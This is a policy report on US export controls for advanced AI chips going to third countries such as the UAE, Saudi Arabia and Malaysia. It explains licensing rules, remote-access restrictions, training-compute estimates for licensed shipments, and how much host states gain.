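# AI chip exports to third countries: assessing and limiting the spread of frontier AI capabilities

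## Background on AI chips, export licences and third countries

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, chiefly to stop China from using them to modernise its armed forces. Growing numbers of the chips go to third countries, meaning countries other than the United States and China that receive or host them, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and France. These sales may build up a friendly country's industry and tie it to American suppliers. They may also give more actors, including Chinese ones, the means to build very capable AI systems, because customers can use chips located in another country. When the United States tightened its controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS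 Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The article links the rise to data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies, which could no longer buy the chips but could apparently still rent them.

### Chips, training and weights

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most such chips descend from graphics processors made for video games, and the Californian company Nvidia designs the majority of them. Data centres hold thousands of these chips in racks of servers, connected by fast links because chips working on the same model must constantly exchange results. The computing power available for a task, called compute, depends on how many chips there are, how fast they are and how long they run.

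A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The computer takes a passage of text with the next word hidden, uses the current weights to guess the word, measures how far off the guess was, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across trillions of words. Later stages of training use other material, such as graded answers to questions, but they adjust the same weights. For a frontier model (one among the most capable in existence at a given time), training takes months and occupies a large part of a company's chips. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, used 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

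Inference means running a trained model. The chips apply the model's fixed weights to a user's question to compute an answer. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but a company with many millions of users, or with models that work on a problem for hours, may need as many chips for inference as it did for training. The weights are an ordinary computer file, small enough to fit on a few portable disks. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without the training data or the people who made it.

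Chips are among the few things a government can control if it wants to slow the spread of such models. Research ideas spread through published papers and engineers who change jobs, and anyone can copy software at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can count, and a data centre with tens of thousands of them uses so much electricity that its owner would struggle to hide it. Very few firms can make them. Belfield finds only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinates nuclear exports.

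When developers improved their models mainly by training bigger ones, a regulator who knew where chips and electricity went could tell which companies were scaling up and roughly predict how good their models would be. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that this information is becoming a less reliable guide, because developers now gain a good deal by having models reason for longer during inference, and more companies may reach the frontier that way. He relied partly on press reports that the largest training runs had begun to disappoint. Those reports are weak evidence, but his concern doesn't depend on them. Export controls still have an effect because inference needs chips too, but an official who considers only training will overlook part of what a shipment can do.

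### How an export licence works

US chip exports are governed by the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces. A BIS licence permits the export of particular goods to a particular recipient, often with conditions. BIS also announces in advance whether it will tend to approve or deny applications. Its October 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for China and a presumption of approval for most of the other destinations where it required a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

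American export regulations still apply after the chips reach their first buyer. They cover re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes in who holds the chips or how they are used within one country. A French reseller therefore needs permission from the US government to send its servers on to a buyer in Shanghai, just as the original seller would have.

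Many exports need no licence, usually because of the destination's country group. The regulations list countries in groups, each labelled with a letter and a number. Group A:5 contains close partners, while the D groups contain countries that concern the US government for various reasons. D:4 covers missile technology concerns, and D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For advanced AI chips, BIS enforces a licence requirement on countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they are also in A:5 or A:6, another partner group.

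The rules treat the four countries named at the start differently. France is in A:5, so the destination alone does not make a licence necessary. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so chips sent there need one. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that this requirement covers most of the Middle East. Malaysia is in none of these groups, and chips could go there freely until November 2026. BIS has since added it to the licence requirement by name, along with four other countries where it sees a high risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of chips, after a lawful sale, to a buyer or place the export terms forbid. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) records the UAE's promotion from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, but BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips there, except where the recipients are UAE government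 bodies or companies on an approved list.

Restricted companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are located. A company is restricted if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a D:5 country, so the Frankfurt branch of a Beijing company counts as Chinese for this purpose. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) reports that the latest rule affects companies from 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

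An end-use rule works differently again. It attaches to what somebody will do with the goods, and it applies when the exporter knows of that use. A shipment to France may need no licence on account of France and still need one on account of its purpose. Approval does not switch such rules off: as the Federal Register notice states, the companies on the UAE list remain subject to them. The newest example is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that will supply restricted companies with large amounts of compute. (Its text has "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older American documents have "AI", after a presidential order that changed the term.)

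Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The United States claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made product if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of that technology or software. Leading AI chips meet this test because they are designed with American software and made in factories that use American machines. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies worldwide and that a chip that meets the test stays under US law after it is built into a foreign board or server. A company in Taipei that builds a server around such a chip and ships it straight to Riyadh therefore needs a US licence.

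### The owner, the operator, the developer and the host state

Several parties can be involved when chips are exported to a country, although news reports tend to speak of chips "going to" a country as if one party there received them and decided everything. In a hypothetical example, a data centre outside Johor Bahru in southern Malaysia, the host state, contains 20,000 advanced chips. The owner is an investment fund in Abu Dhabi, which paid for the chips and leases them out. The operator is a Malaysian company that runs the building, employs the technicians and issues the passwords. The developer is a start-up in Paris that rents 15,000 of the chips over the network and trains a model on them.

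Each of the four parties can do things that the others cannot. The fund can sell the chips or ship them elsewhere when the lease runs out. The operator sees who logs in and can cut a customer off within minutes. The start-up decides what to train and holds the rights to the weights, but for months those weights are stored in a building that its engineers may never have visited and where the operator's staff have physical access to the machines. Malaysia can send inspectors, seize equipment, or forbid the operator to answer questions from a foreign government. A promise from one party binds only that party. For example, a promise by the Malaysian government to stop smuggling would give no assurance about the start-up's model, and a promise by the start-up to test its model for dangerous abilities would not keep the chips in Johor.

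Now suppose the start-up leaves and a subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen takes over its 15,000 chips, which stay in place under the same owner. Rules written for shipments were long hard to apply to this kind of remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network from somewhere else. BIS had earlier advised that a firm which merely provides computing capacity exports nothing to its customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recalls. The October 2023 rule did restrict chips sent abroad "for" a company with headquarters in China, but it left open whether chips in Johor with a tenant from Shenzhen were covered. BIS now maintains that they always were. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about such past arrangements contestable, and the older guidance lends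 that view some support. In future, a change of tenant at this scale will itself require a licence, which the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain, even if that party had no role in the original export.

One company often fills several of these roles. An American cloud provider that builds a data centre in France and trains its own models there is the owner, operator and developer, while the French state is a separate party with its own powers.

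### Proliferation and the comparison with nuclear material

Proliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means in AI that new parties gain the ability to train, run or copy a frontier model. Training a model takes a great many chips. Running one takes its weights and fewer chips, and copying one requires only access to the computer where the weights are stored.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare chips to uranium in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that atomic power depended on uranium, so the states that held it could set rules for others, bargain over treaties and slow the spread of the bomb. The three (an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of a data company) want governments to know where every high-end chip is, much as they account for fissile material. Belfield goes further and sketches a treaty under which only states with certified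 AI regulation could import the best chips. The comparison works well for the inputs, because advanced chips are scarce, physical objects that an inspector can count, and by Belfield's figures their supply is more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment.

Unlike highly enriched uranium, which has few civilian buyers, AI chips are used overwhelmingly for civilian work. The same chip can help design a missile, read medical scans or draft letters for a bank. Refusing to sell chips therefore nearly always harms some ordinary user. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this tension in its October 2023 rule, writing that it had tried in the previous year's controls not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade".

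Model weights have no nuclear counterpart. Missing uranium leaves a gap in the inventory, but a thief can copy weights and leave the original file in place. The thief also avoids the expense of training, and even a perfect count of the world's chips would not reveal the theft. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat protecting weights, tracking chips and preventing misuse as three separate tasks. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 briefly added a control on the weights of advanced models to American export law, but BIS never enforced the rule and removed the control in November 2026. Unlike uranium, chips can also be used remotely, so someone in Shenzhen can rent chips in Johor and download the results.

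The amount of fissile material in a bomb depends mostly on physics and has changed little in decades, but the amount of computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods. Each generation of chips also does more work for the same money. A model that only a handful of companies could train in one year may be within reach of many a few years later. Belfield concedes that large algorithmic improvements, or methods for spreading one training run over many small sites, would weaken the case for his nuclear-style institutions. Limiting chips can hold a country back from the current frontier, but it cannot permanently keep any fixed level of capability out of reach. An official who compares a chip sale with a uranium sale is therefore likely to expect too much from refusing it.

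### The rules since 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China, and in October 2023 it extended them to more countries and to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. That month the United States and the UAE concluded a technology agreement, and Nvidia announced a sale of chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. In November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed chip sales to Humain and to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. On 10 July 2026 BIS gave the UAE government and a list of approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence. On 19 November 2026 the remote-access rule took effect and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

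## Estimating what a shipment of chips could train

Exporters applying to ship AI chips state how many the buyer wants, which type they are and where they will run. An official can use this to estimate how large a model the buyer could train and compare it with existing models. The calculation is a single multiplication, but two of its terms are assumptions, and misreading the manufacturer's data sheet can double the result.

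### The training-compute formula

Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

The official first counts the chips that one customer can use together on one job. If an operator will split a shipment among ten tenants, the count is lower than the shipment's total.

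A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits (binary digits) it uses for each number. Using fewer bits lets the chip do more operations per second but increases rounding errors, and training fails if these grow too large. Developers have mostly trained in 16-bit precision, and some now do much of the work in 8-bit. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, its leading chip of 2023, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. According to a footnote, this speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. Large training runs seldom use this shortcut, so an estimate should use half the listed speed, about 989 trillion operations per second.

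Utilisation is the share of their theoretical speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and for results from other chips. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s. It is therefore reasonable to assume 40 per cent for a competent team, though a new team may do worse.

A training run of 90 days (7.8 million seconds) is a convenient assumption. Developers can train for longer, but better methods and faster chips appear in the meantime, so at some point they do better to start again.

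The official can then compare the result with estimates for known models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (a 2 followed by 25 zeros). Its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶. Neither company has published its own figure, and either estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

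If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, those figures give a second estimate of the training operations. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta also reported that the training took about 31 million H100-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chip formula gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations for those hours. The two estimates differ by about 15 per cent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a licensing decision.

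### Total processing performance

American export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP). According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and the industry counts that as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. Since data sheets already count this way, the definition comes down to:

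TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its rating is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from getting a higher rating just because it uses shorter numbers. At 8 bits the H100 runs twice as fast, but its rating is still about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). If a chip's rating differs across bit lengths, the highest one counts.

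Under the February 2025 text, a TPP of 4,800 or more put a data-centre chip in the most strictly controlled class, and the H100 has more than three times that. BIS kept the definition in January 2026, when it began case-by-case review of sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200. The same rule also limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory. TPP does not measure this speed, which often determines how fast a chip can run a finished model.

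TPP is also a rate, so it doesn't account for how long the chips are used. A customer who rents a given TPP for a year can do four times as much training as one who rents it for three months.

### A cluster at the 12 million TPP threshold

Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, a data centre may supply restricted companies with up to 12 million aggregate TPP before the new licence requirement applies. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned. Dividing by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, the figure in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The Vanguard USA, a news site, quotes TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750. With 750 chips, 40 per cent utilisation and 90 days, the formula gives (arithmetic):

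750 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is roughly a ninth of the estimated training compute of GPT-4, a model from early 2023. On the same assumptions, the cluster would need more than two years to match it. The cluster would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 13 months. As Caputo explains, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model at that level poses systemic risk. A restricted company that stays below the threshold therefore can't train anything near the current frontier from scratch at one site.

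### The 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain

The licences that the Commerce Department granted in November 2025 are much larger. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman reports that G42 and Humain may each buy up to 35,000 GB300s. These belong to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100 and H200. Nvidia's data sheet lists 360 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits for a rack of 72 processors, again with sparsity. Halving that and dividing by 72 gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for each processor, about two and a half times the speed of an H100. For one company's allotment over 90 days (arithmetic):

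35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations

This is more than ten times the estimate for GPT-4 and a little over half the estimate for Grok 4. The cluster would match the Grok 4 estimate in about 165 days. One allotment is therefore enough to train a model of mid-2025 scale, though such a model is no longer at the frontier by the end of 2026.

The answer changes considerably with the assumptions. The table varies them, starting from the case just worked (all arithmetic).

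| Processors | Precision | Utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Days to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 16-bit | 40% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 165 |
| 35,000 | 16-bit | 30% | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 220 |
| 35,000 | 16-bit | 50% | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 132 |
| 35,000 | 8-bit | 40% | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 83 |
| 70,000 | 16-bit | 40% | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 83 |
| 70,000 | 8-bit | 40% | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 41 |

Utilisation matters least, because few teams fall far outside 30 to 50 per cent. Moving to 8-bit precision doubles the theoretical speed, but developers usually keep some steps at 16 bits, so the real gain is smaller than the table shows.

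The table includes rows with 70,000 processors because the name "GB300" is ambiguous. Nvidia uses it for a unit that joins two Blackwell processors to one central processor, while officials and journalists often use it for a single Blackwell processor. The Middle East Institute memo seems to count single processors. It says that a gigawatt of data-centre power supports roughly 500,000 chips, or 2,000 watts per chip. One Blackwell processor of this type can draw about 1,400 watts, so two would exceed that allowance. The licences may count chips differently from the memo, so an official with the application should check the part number.

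Whether a data centre crosses a legal threshold can depend on the numerical precision assumed and on how its processors are counted. According to Caputo, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, covered data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. At 16 bits, 35,000 GB300 processors have a capacity of 0.875 × 10²⁰, which is below that threshold. At 8 bits, or if each of the 35,000 were counted as a pair, the same order of chips would have been well above it.

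The TPP threshold is somewhat stricter for a customer who rents the newest hardware. A GB300 processor has a TPP of 40,000 based on its 16-bit speed, so 300 of them would reach the threshold of 12 million. But Nvidia gave the chip extra speed at 4 bits, which raises its TPP to about 60,000, so 200 are enough. Those 200 processors can do only two thirds as much 16-bit training as the 760 H100s that reach the same threshold.

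### The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE plans to import far more than the first 35,000 chips. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes the May 2025 agreement as including a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and American support for importing 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At 500,000 chips per gigawatt, the finished campus would hold 2.5 million chips, about five years of imports. If all of them were GB300s working on one model, they would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days (arithmetic), nearly 40 times the estimate for Grok 4's training compute. They would match Grok 4's training compute in a little over two days and GPT-4's in a little over two hours.

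Nobody is likely to use the campus that way, partly because text would run short. A common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20 tokens for each weight. Combined with the six-operations rule, this means a run of 1.9 × 10²⁸ operations would need a model of nearly 13 trillion weights and some 250 trillion tokens of text. Caputo cites an estimate of around 300 trillion tokens for the world's entire stock of text, and says the leading models of early 2025 were trained on around 15 trillion. The owners would more probably divide the chips among several developers, or among the other uses described below. Later chips will also do more work per watt, so a campus completed around 2030 could have a total well above the one calculated here. By this estimate, a site of this size could support several frontier developers at once, and an official who approves each year's shipment separately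 may never see an application that reveals that capacity.

### Experiments, reinforcement learning and separate sites

The formula assumes that all the chips are used for the final training run. Before that run, a developer trains many smaller models to find out which methods and data work. Egan counts the ability to run such experiments among the main advantages of a country with a lot of compute. If a developer in the Gulf had 35,000 chips and used three quarters of them for experiments, matching Grok 4 would take 660 days instead of 165. A developer that can copy published methods needs fewer experiments, so it gets more out of the same shipment than one that has to discover those methods itself.

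Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason, complicates the calculation. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked. Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts, including the failures, which the six-operations rule doesn't count. Caputo doubts that the compute thresholds in current law capture gains of this kind, unless regulators stretch the meaning of "training". The number of chips is a better basis for an estimate than the size of the published model, because the chip formula covers every operation the hardware can perform, whatever its purpose.

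The formula also assumes that the chips sit together on fast links, since slow connections would leave them idle. But researchers have developed methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their results. These methods are somewhat less efficient, but they let a developer combine small sites. Ten clusters, each just under 12 million TPP, could perform up to 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days (arithmetic), slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by adding together the compute of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is debatable whether ten sites under different operators, exchanging results once an hour, fit that description.

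Generating attempts for reinforcement learning needs even less communication, because each chip or small group of chips can work on its own problems. As developers put more of their compute into this stage, the size of the largest site becomes a weaker guide to what a company with many sites can do.

### Running many copies of a model

The same chips can run models as well as train them, and for some risks running them matters more. Producing one token takes about two operations per weight. The following estimates assume that the model uses 200 billion weights for each token, that the chips reach only 10 per cent of their peak speed because reading the weights from memory slows them down, and that each copy writes 50 tokens a second, which is faster than a person can read. On these assumptions, 35,000 GB300 processors could run about 440,000 copies at once, and the 750 H100s at the TPP threshold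 about 3,700.

A cluster that would need more than two years to repeat GPT-4's training could run thousands of copies of a far better model within days, if its user had the weights. The user could have stolen them or downloaded them from a developer that publishes its weights. Several thousand copies writing software or looking for security flaws around the clock could do as much work as a large organisation. ChinaTalk judges the 12 million TPP threshold low enough to catch large deployments of this kind as well as training.

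Existing models also make new ones easier to develop. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, at a fraction of the original cost. Egan notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, that the two performed about equally well, and that many observers suspect R1 drew on OpenAI's work. For such reasons, ChinaTalk expects the gap between American and Chinese models to be narrower than the gap in compute. The formula gives an upper limit only for training from scratch, and a buyer who starts from someone else's model can end up with a more capable model than its own compute would suggest.

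### Efficiency, access and performance

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown analyse who benefits as better methods and cheaper computing lower the cost of training. Both help a buyer who is still choosing chips, but after the chips are delivered, only better methods can improve what the buyer can train on them.

As training becomes more efficient, more actors have enough resources to train a model of a given performance (the access effect). Every actor can also train a better model than before with the same resources (the performance effect). Because this includes the actors who own the most chips, they can reach new capabilities first and stay ahead while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

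The two worked examples show both effects. Egan gives a common estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, so training becomes eight times as efficient in two years. In 90 days, the cluster at the TPP threshold could then achieve what takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations today, and the 35,000 GB300s could achieve what takes 2.2 × 10²⁷. The small cluster could train more capable models than it can today, but the large one would still have nearly 120 times as much compute.

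OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 44 months before the remote-access rule took effect. If the compute needed for the same performance halved every eight months, it would have fallen over that period by a factor of about 45, to 4.4 × 10²³ operations, which the threshold cluster could perform in about 17 days (arithmetic). This result is very sensitive to the halving time. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, whose 2024 work is the usual source for the eight-month figure, gave a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. At 5 months the cluster would need less than two days, and at 14 months about three months. Ho and colleagues fitted their estimate to language models from 2012 to 2023, before reasoning models appeared, so applying it to 2026 is an extrapolation.

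Later work suggests that small clusters benefit less than the average rate implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations in small experiments and found that much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If that holds for recent methods too, the owners of the largest clusters get more of the benefit, and access spreads more slowly than the calculation for GPT-4 suggests. Developers also keep some of their best methods secret, but published weights and distillation let small owners skip much of the training. The evidence that algorithmic progress widens access is strong, but estimates of how quickly it does so for a particular buyer could be off by several-fold.

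The trend affects any legal threshold set as a fixed number of operations or TPP. If the 12 million TPP limit is meant to keep a certain dangerous capability out of reach, BIS would have to keep lowering it. At the eight-month rate, the limit would need to fall to 1.5 million TPP after two years, or about 95 H100s, a cluster that a university or medium-sized firm might rent for ordinary work. If the limit is meant to keep restricted companies a certain distance behind the frontier, BIS could leave it where it is or even raise it, because the leaders keep buying more compute. The cost of a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A company held to a fixed amount of compute therefore falls further behind, even as its own models improve.

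The right purpose for a chip limit depends on the danger. In military or commercial competition, relative position matters a great deal, and the performance effect favours whoever has the most chips. For a capability that does serious harm once it reaches a certain level, such as help with making a biological weapon, a better model in another country protects people only if somebody uses it to build defences. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that governments should expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually and use the time before then to prepare. The value of a chip limit then depends on how governments use the delay.

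### How compute is distributed among countries

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries combined. They take the figure from the Sovereign AI Index, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in April 2026.

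An older survey by Epoch AI gives a similar total and shows how uncertain it is. In 2025 its researchers compiled a list of about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, press reports and other public records. About 75 per cent of the computing power on the list was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The researchers estimated that the list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. Companies publicise some sites and keep quiet about others, and Chinese owners have had particular reason for discretion since the export controls began. The American lead is too large for these gaps to put it in doubt, but the shares of individual third countries are not known precisely.

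The estimate also depends on whether "control" refers to the chips' host state, owner or user. ChinaTalk counts the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. By this measure, G42's 35,000 GB300 processors come to about 88,000. For November 2026, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents suitable for frontier training, about a third of all the compute they have for that purpose. Counting by location would attribute most of these chips to Malaysia and its neighbours, even though Chinese companies use them.

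These figures come from a model, and the authors call them illustrative. The frontier-training total includes only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. The rented share depends on that definition, and is about a fifth when all Chinese compute is included. In April 2026 the authors had put that share at more than a third, but they revised it after building a new model.

Third countries' share can also change quickly. According to ChinaTalk's reading of Epoch's data, sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, eight times G42's first allotment. The Abu Dhabi campus would hold about 6.3 million H100-equivalents if its owners filled it with GB300 processors. That is more than the roughly 3.6 million the same model implies for all of China's frontier training in November 2026 (arithmetic),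 although China will have added many more chips by the time the campus is complete.

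## Judging what the host country would gain

The number of chips at a site limits what anyone could do there. How much the host state benefits depends on who controls the chips and whose models run on them. With identical hardware, one government may be able to train its own models while another collects little more than rent and tax.

### Five questions about the host

1. **Who owns the chips?** The contract names a company, so the assessor has to find out who appoints its board.
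2. **Who schedules the work on them?** Software called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips. Whoever administers it decides whether a ministry's job or a foreign tenant's job runs tonight.
3. **Are frontier weights stored there?** Chips can't run a model without holding its weights in memory, so any site that runs a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) has a copy. A site that merely forwards questions to a model in Virginia has none.
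4. **Can a domestic developer train on them?** Training needs a large connected block of chips for months, and people who know how to use it. A right to rent leftover hours is not enough.
5. **What could the state do with the result?** This depends on whether its laws let it compel the operator, which agencies would use the models, and for what.

The host country might train its own frontier model, run strong models at scale, or gain bargaining power over the foreign firms that depend on the site.

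Good evidence that a host country is gaining the ability to develop its own advanced AI models would be chips reserved for a domestic developer, staff who have managed large training runs, and finished models that do well in independent tests. A data center's announced power capacity, in megawatts, is not evidence of any of these.

A country that wants to run strong models at scale needs working chips, electricity and the right to use a model's weights, whoever trained them. The assessor should look for service contracts and figures on actual use. The supplier can also withdraw the model, even if the host keeps all its chips. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from domestic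 ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

A host country could gain influence over foreign firms without training any models itself. Its bargaining power depends on what share of a firm's computing capacity is in the country, how long the firm would need to replace it, and what the contract lets each side do. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, warns that American firms might act differently on governance or human rights to keep their access to Gulf money and markets.

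### Chips announced, licensed and delivered in the Gulf

Press reports often don't distinguish between the number of chips a company hopes to buy, the number the US government has allowed it to buy, and the number it has received. In the Gulf, these numbers differ enormously.

Chavez reports that the UAE's preliminary agreement of May 2025 was for 500,000 chips a year, of which 100,000 would go to G42 and 400,000 to American firms building in the country. The licence of November 2025 covered 35,000 chips. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 before the July 2026 rule removed the need for a licence.

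In Saudi Arabia, Humain spoke of 600,000 chips over three years. Just Security reports that it received a licence for 35,000 and got at least some of them in December 2025. By September 2026 it was running a cloud service on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and a separate system of AMD chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of chips in either.

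| | Announced | Licensed | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 500,000 a year, 100,000 of them for G42 | Up to 35,000 for G42; no licence needed since July 2026 | A first batch, number unknown |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 over three years (Humain's figure) | Up to 35,000 for Humain | Some Blackwell and AMD chips in service, number unknown |

The licences amount to 7 per cent of the UAE's announced imports for one year and about 6 per cent of Humain's three-year figure (our calculation).

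The table leaves out chips that American companies operate in the region. The US government approved exports to a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE in September 2024. Microsoft, which runs the cloud on these chips, said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there. That converts to roughly 6,800 H100s, the next generation of chip.

Reports of a deployment can also overstate how many chips the host country has. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) is about another Emirati company, but the same expansion includes a data centre in the United States, so some of the 16,000 chips may be outside Abu Dhabi or not yet installed.

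### The United Arab Emirates

Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, is a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Its ownership is tied directly to the state, because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

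Chavez expects OpenAI and other American firms to operate the models and cloud services at Stargate UAE, while the Emirati side provides land, money and buildings. Microsoft similarly runs its Azure cloud in G42's data centers, under a binding agreement with the company that provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. That agreement doesn't appear to cover G42's other projects. If OpenAI runs its closed models at Stargate, their weights will be in Abu Dhabi, but the Emirati landlord will have no right to use them outside the service it buys.

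How much training the UAE could do itself depends on G42's own share of the chips. If G42 received its 100,000 chips in one year and used them all on one model, they could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, some 50 per cent more than the estimate for Grok 4. The UAE also has people who have trained large models. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, trained the country's best-known model, Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights, on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule that took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. The institute used chips rented from Amazon, not hardware in the UAE. K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released in September 2025, started from the published weights of Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. K2 Think's successor uses a base model that the university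 trained itself.

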